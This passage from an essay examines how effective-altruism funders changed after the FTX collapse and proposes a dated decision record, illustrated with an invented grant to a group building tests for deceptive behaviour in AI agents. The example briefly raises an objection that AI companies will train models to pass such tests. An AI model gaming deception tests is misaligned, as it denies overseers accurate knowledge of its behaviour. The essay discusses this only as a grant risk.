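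Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, has confirmed a narrower change. It announced that it would leave a few smaller causes, which made up less than 5% of its yearly grants, and that by default it would not enter new ones soon. But it also planned to keep increasing its grants in most existing areas, and someone on the funder's side explained that AI safety deserved more of its resources for the time being. A choice of priorities would explain that decision just as well as fear of blame would.

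There is no clear trend in people's willingness to accuse executives. Alexander thought the movement had taken the lessons of FTX to heart, and the OpenAI directors later acted against a chief executive they distrusted. In the 2024 thread, a critic of working inside AI companies said it would be hard to find anyone to debate, because most opponents had confidentiality obligations or did not want to imply anything bad about Anthropic. But people were also reluctant before 2022, as the private handling of the warnings about Sam Bankman-Fried shows.

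On the projection made before the FTX collapse, losing the Future Fund would raise Open Philanthropy's share of the funding from 59% to 83%, if nothing else changed. This concentration, which blame did not cause, makes blame more powerful because a grantee who offends the main funder has few other funders to ask.

The best-documented and least controversial change is the new vetting at 80,000 Hours. It responds to a specific weakness, and the charity would have been right to adopt it even if FTX had survived.

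### When caution is correct

More caution may be the right response to what people have learned. lukeprog argues that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks has come from dozens of people working for years behind the scenes. Examples include government AI safety institutes, export controls on chips and companies' safety policies. People doing such work need officials and companies to trust them, and they could lose that trust after a scandal at their funder. This argument comes from someone at the funder, but it gives a reason for caution other than protecting people's jobs.

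The case for a strict funding rule depends on how much damage a scandal would do. Suppose 80 of 100 proposals carry little risk, but staff can prove this for only 40. A strict rule that funds only those 40 rejects the other 40 good proposals, which loses 80 units of value if each is worth 2. A looser rule would fund all 80, but also 2 risky proposals by mistake, each with a 10% chance of causing a scandal. The strict rule therefore prevents 0.2 scandals on average, so it is better only if one scandal does more than 400 units of damage (80 ÷ 0.2), the value of 200 good grants.

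After FTX, a funder might well believe that a scandal could be that damaging. A funder that believes this should write down its numerical estimate so that staff can challenge it. If nobody can say what the rule protects, the rule is more likely to be defensive.

### A record to write before deciding

A short record written before the decision makes it easier to tell an error from bad luck later, and to admit the error. It should list the options, the reasons for the choice, the probability of each important result, a date for review, the conditions under which the decision-maker will admit a mistake, and the objections people have made, including those from hostile critics. After FTX failed, one forum member argued that people should move towards the views of whoever had predicted events better, whatever the critics' motives, while checking that those critics had not made vague warnings more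 specific afterwards.

A record can itself become a defensive document. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) points out that a well-documented approval can rest on poor evidence, and that an accurate recommendation doesn't prove good judgment either. Its definition of good judgment includes the ability to revise when the grounds change. It helps if someone outside the organisation holds a dated copy of the record and if the writer gives numbers that could turn out to be wrong.

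The example below is for an invented grant to an invented group.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and decision | 12 October 2026. Whether to fund Lantern, six researchers who build tests for deceptive behaviour in AI agents. Decision due 26 October. |
| Options | (a) $2 million over two years. (b) $800,000 for one year. (c) Pay an AI company to build similar tests. (d) Nothing. |
| Choice and reasons | Option (b). Lantern's last test found real faults in two models. One year is long enough to learn whether the method works on newer ones. A company might not publish what it found. |
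| Probabilities by October 2027 | A company uses the tests before a release: 25%. Useful results that no company uses: 15%. Nothing useful: 60%. Separately, the work helps someone build more capable agents: 10%. |
| What success must be worth | At least $3.2 million ($0.8 million ÷ 0.25), and more once the possible harm is counted. |
| Known objections | An outside researcher wrote on 3 October that companies will train models to pass the tests. Answer: Lantern will keep half of them private. Chance that the objection still proves right: 30%. Another funder refused because Lantern has no manager. Answer: the budget pays for one. |
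| Personal ties | The programme officer once worked with Lantern's director, so a colleague without ties makes the final decision. |
| Facts still missing | Whether companies will give access to unreleased models. One has agreed in writing and one has not replied. |
| Early check | 12 April 2027. If no company has given access, start no new work and plan for closure. |
| Review | 25 October 2027, by an outsider who grades this record before seeing the results. |
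| An error of judgment, if | Lantern already had failed tests in October 2026 that the funder did not ask to see, or the written promise of access was weaker than this record assumes. |
| An error of execution, if | The manager was never hired, or the April check did not happen. |
| Bad luck, if | Lantern did the planned work with the promised access, and the method failed on newer models. |
| Publication | Everything except names, within a month of the review, whatever the result. |

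If Lantern produces nothing useful, the reviewer will see that the funder gave this outcome a 60% chance and will have little reason to mark the decision down. If its tests help someone build more capable agents, the reviewer can check whether 10% was a reasonable estimate in October 2026. A funder that writes thirty such records a year, with five probabilities in each, will have 150 forecasts to score. It can then check whether the things its staff call 25% likely happen about a quarter of the time, and it doesn't have to judge a staff member by the result of a single grant.
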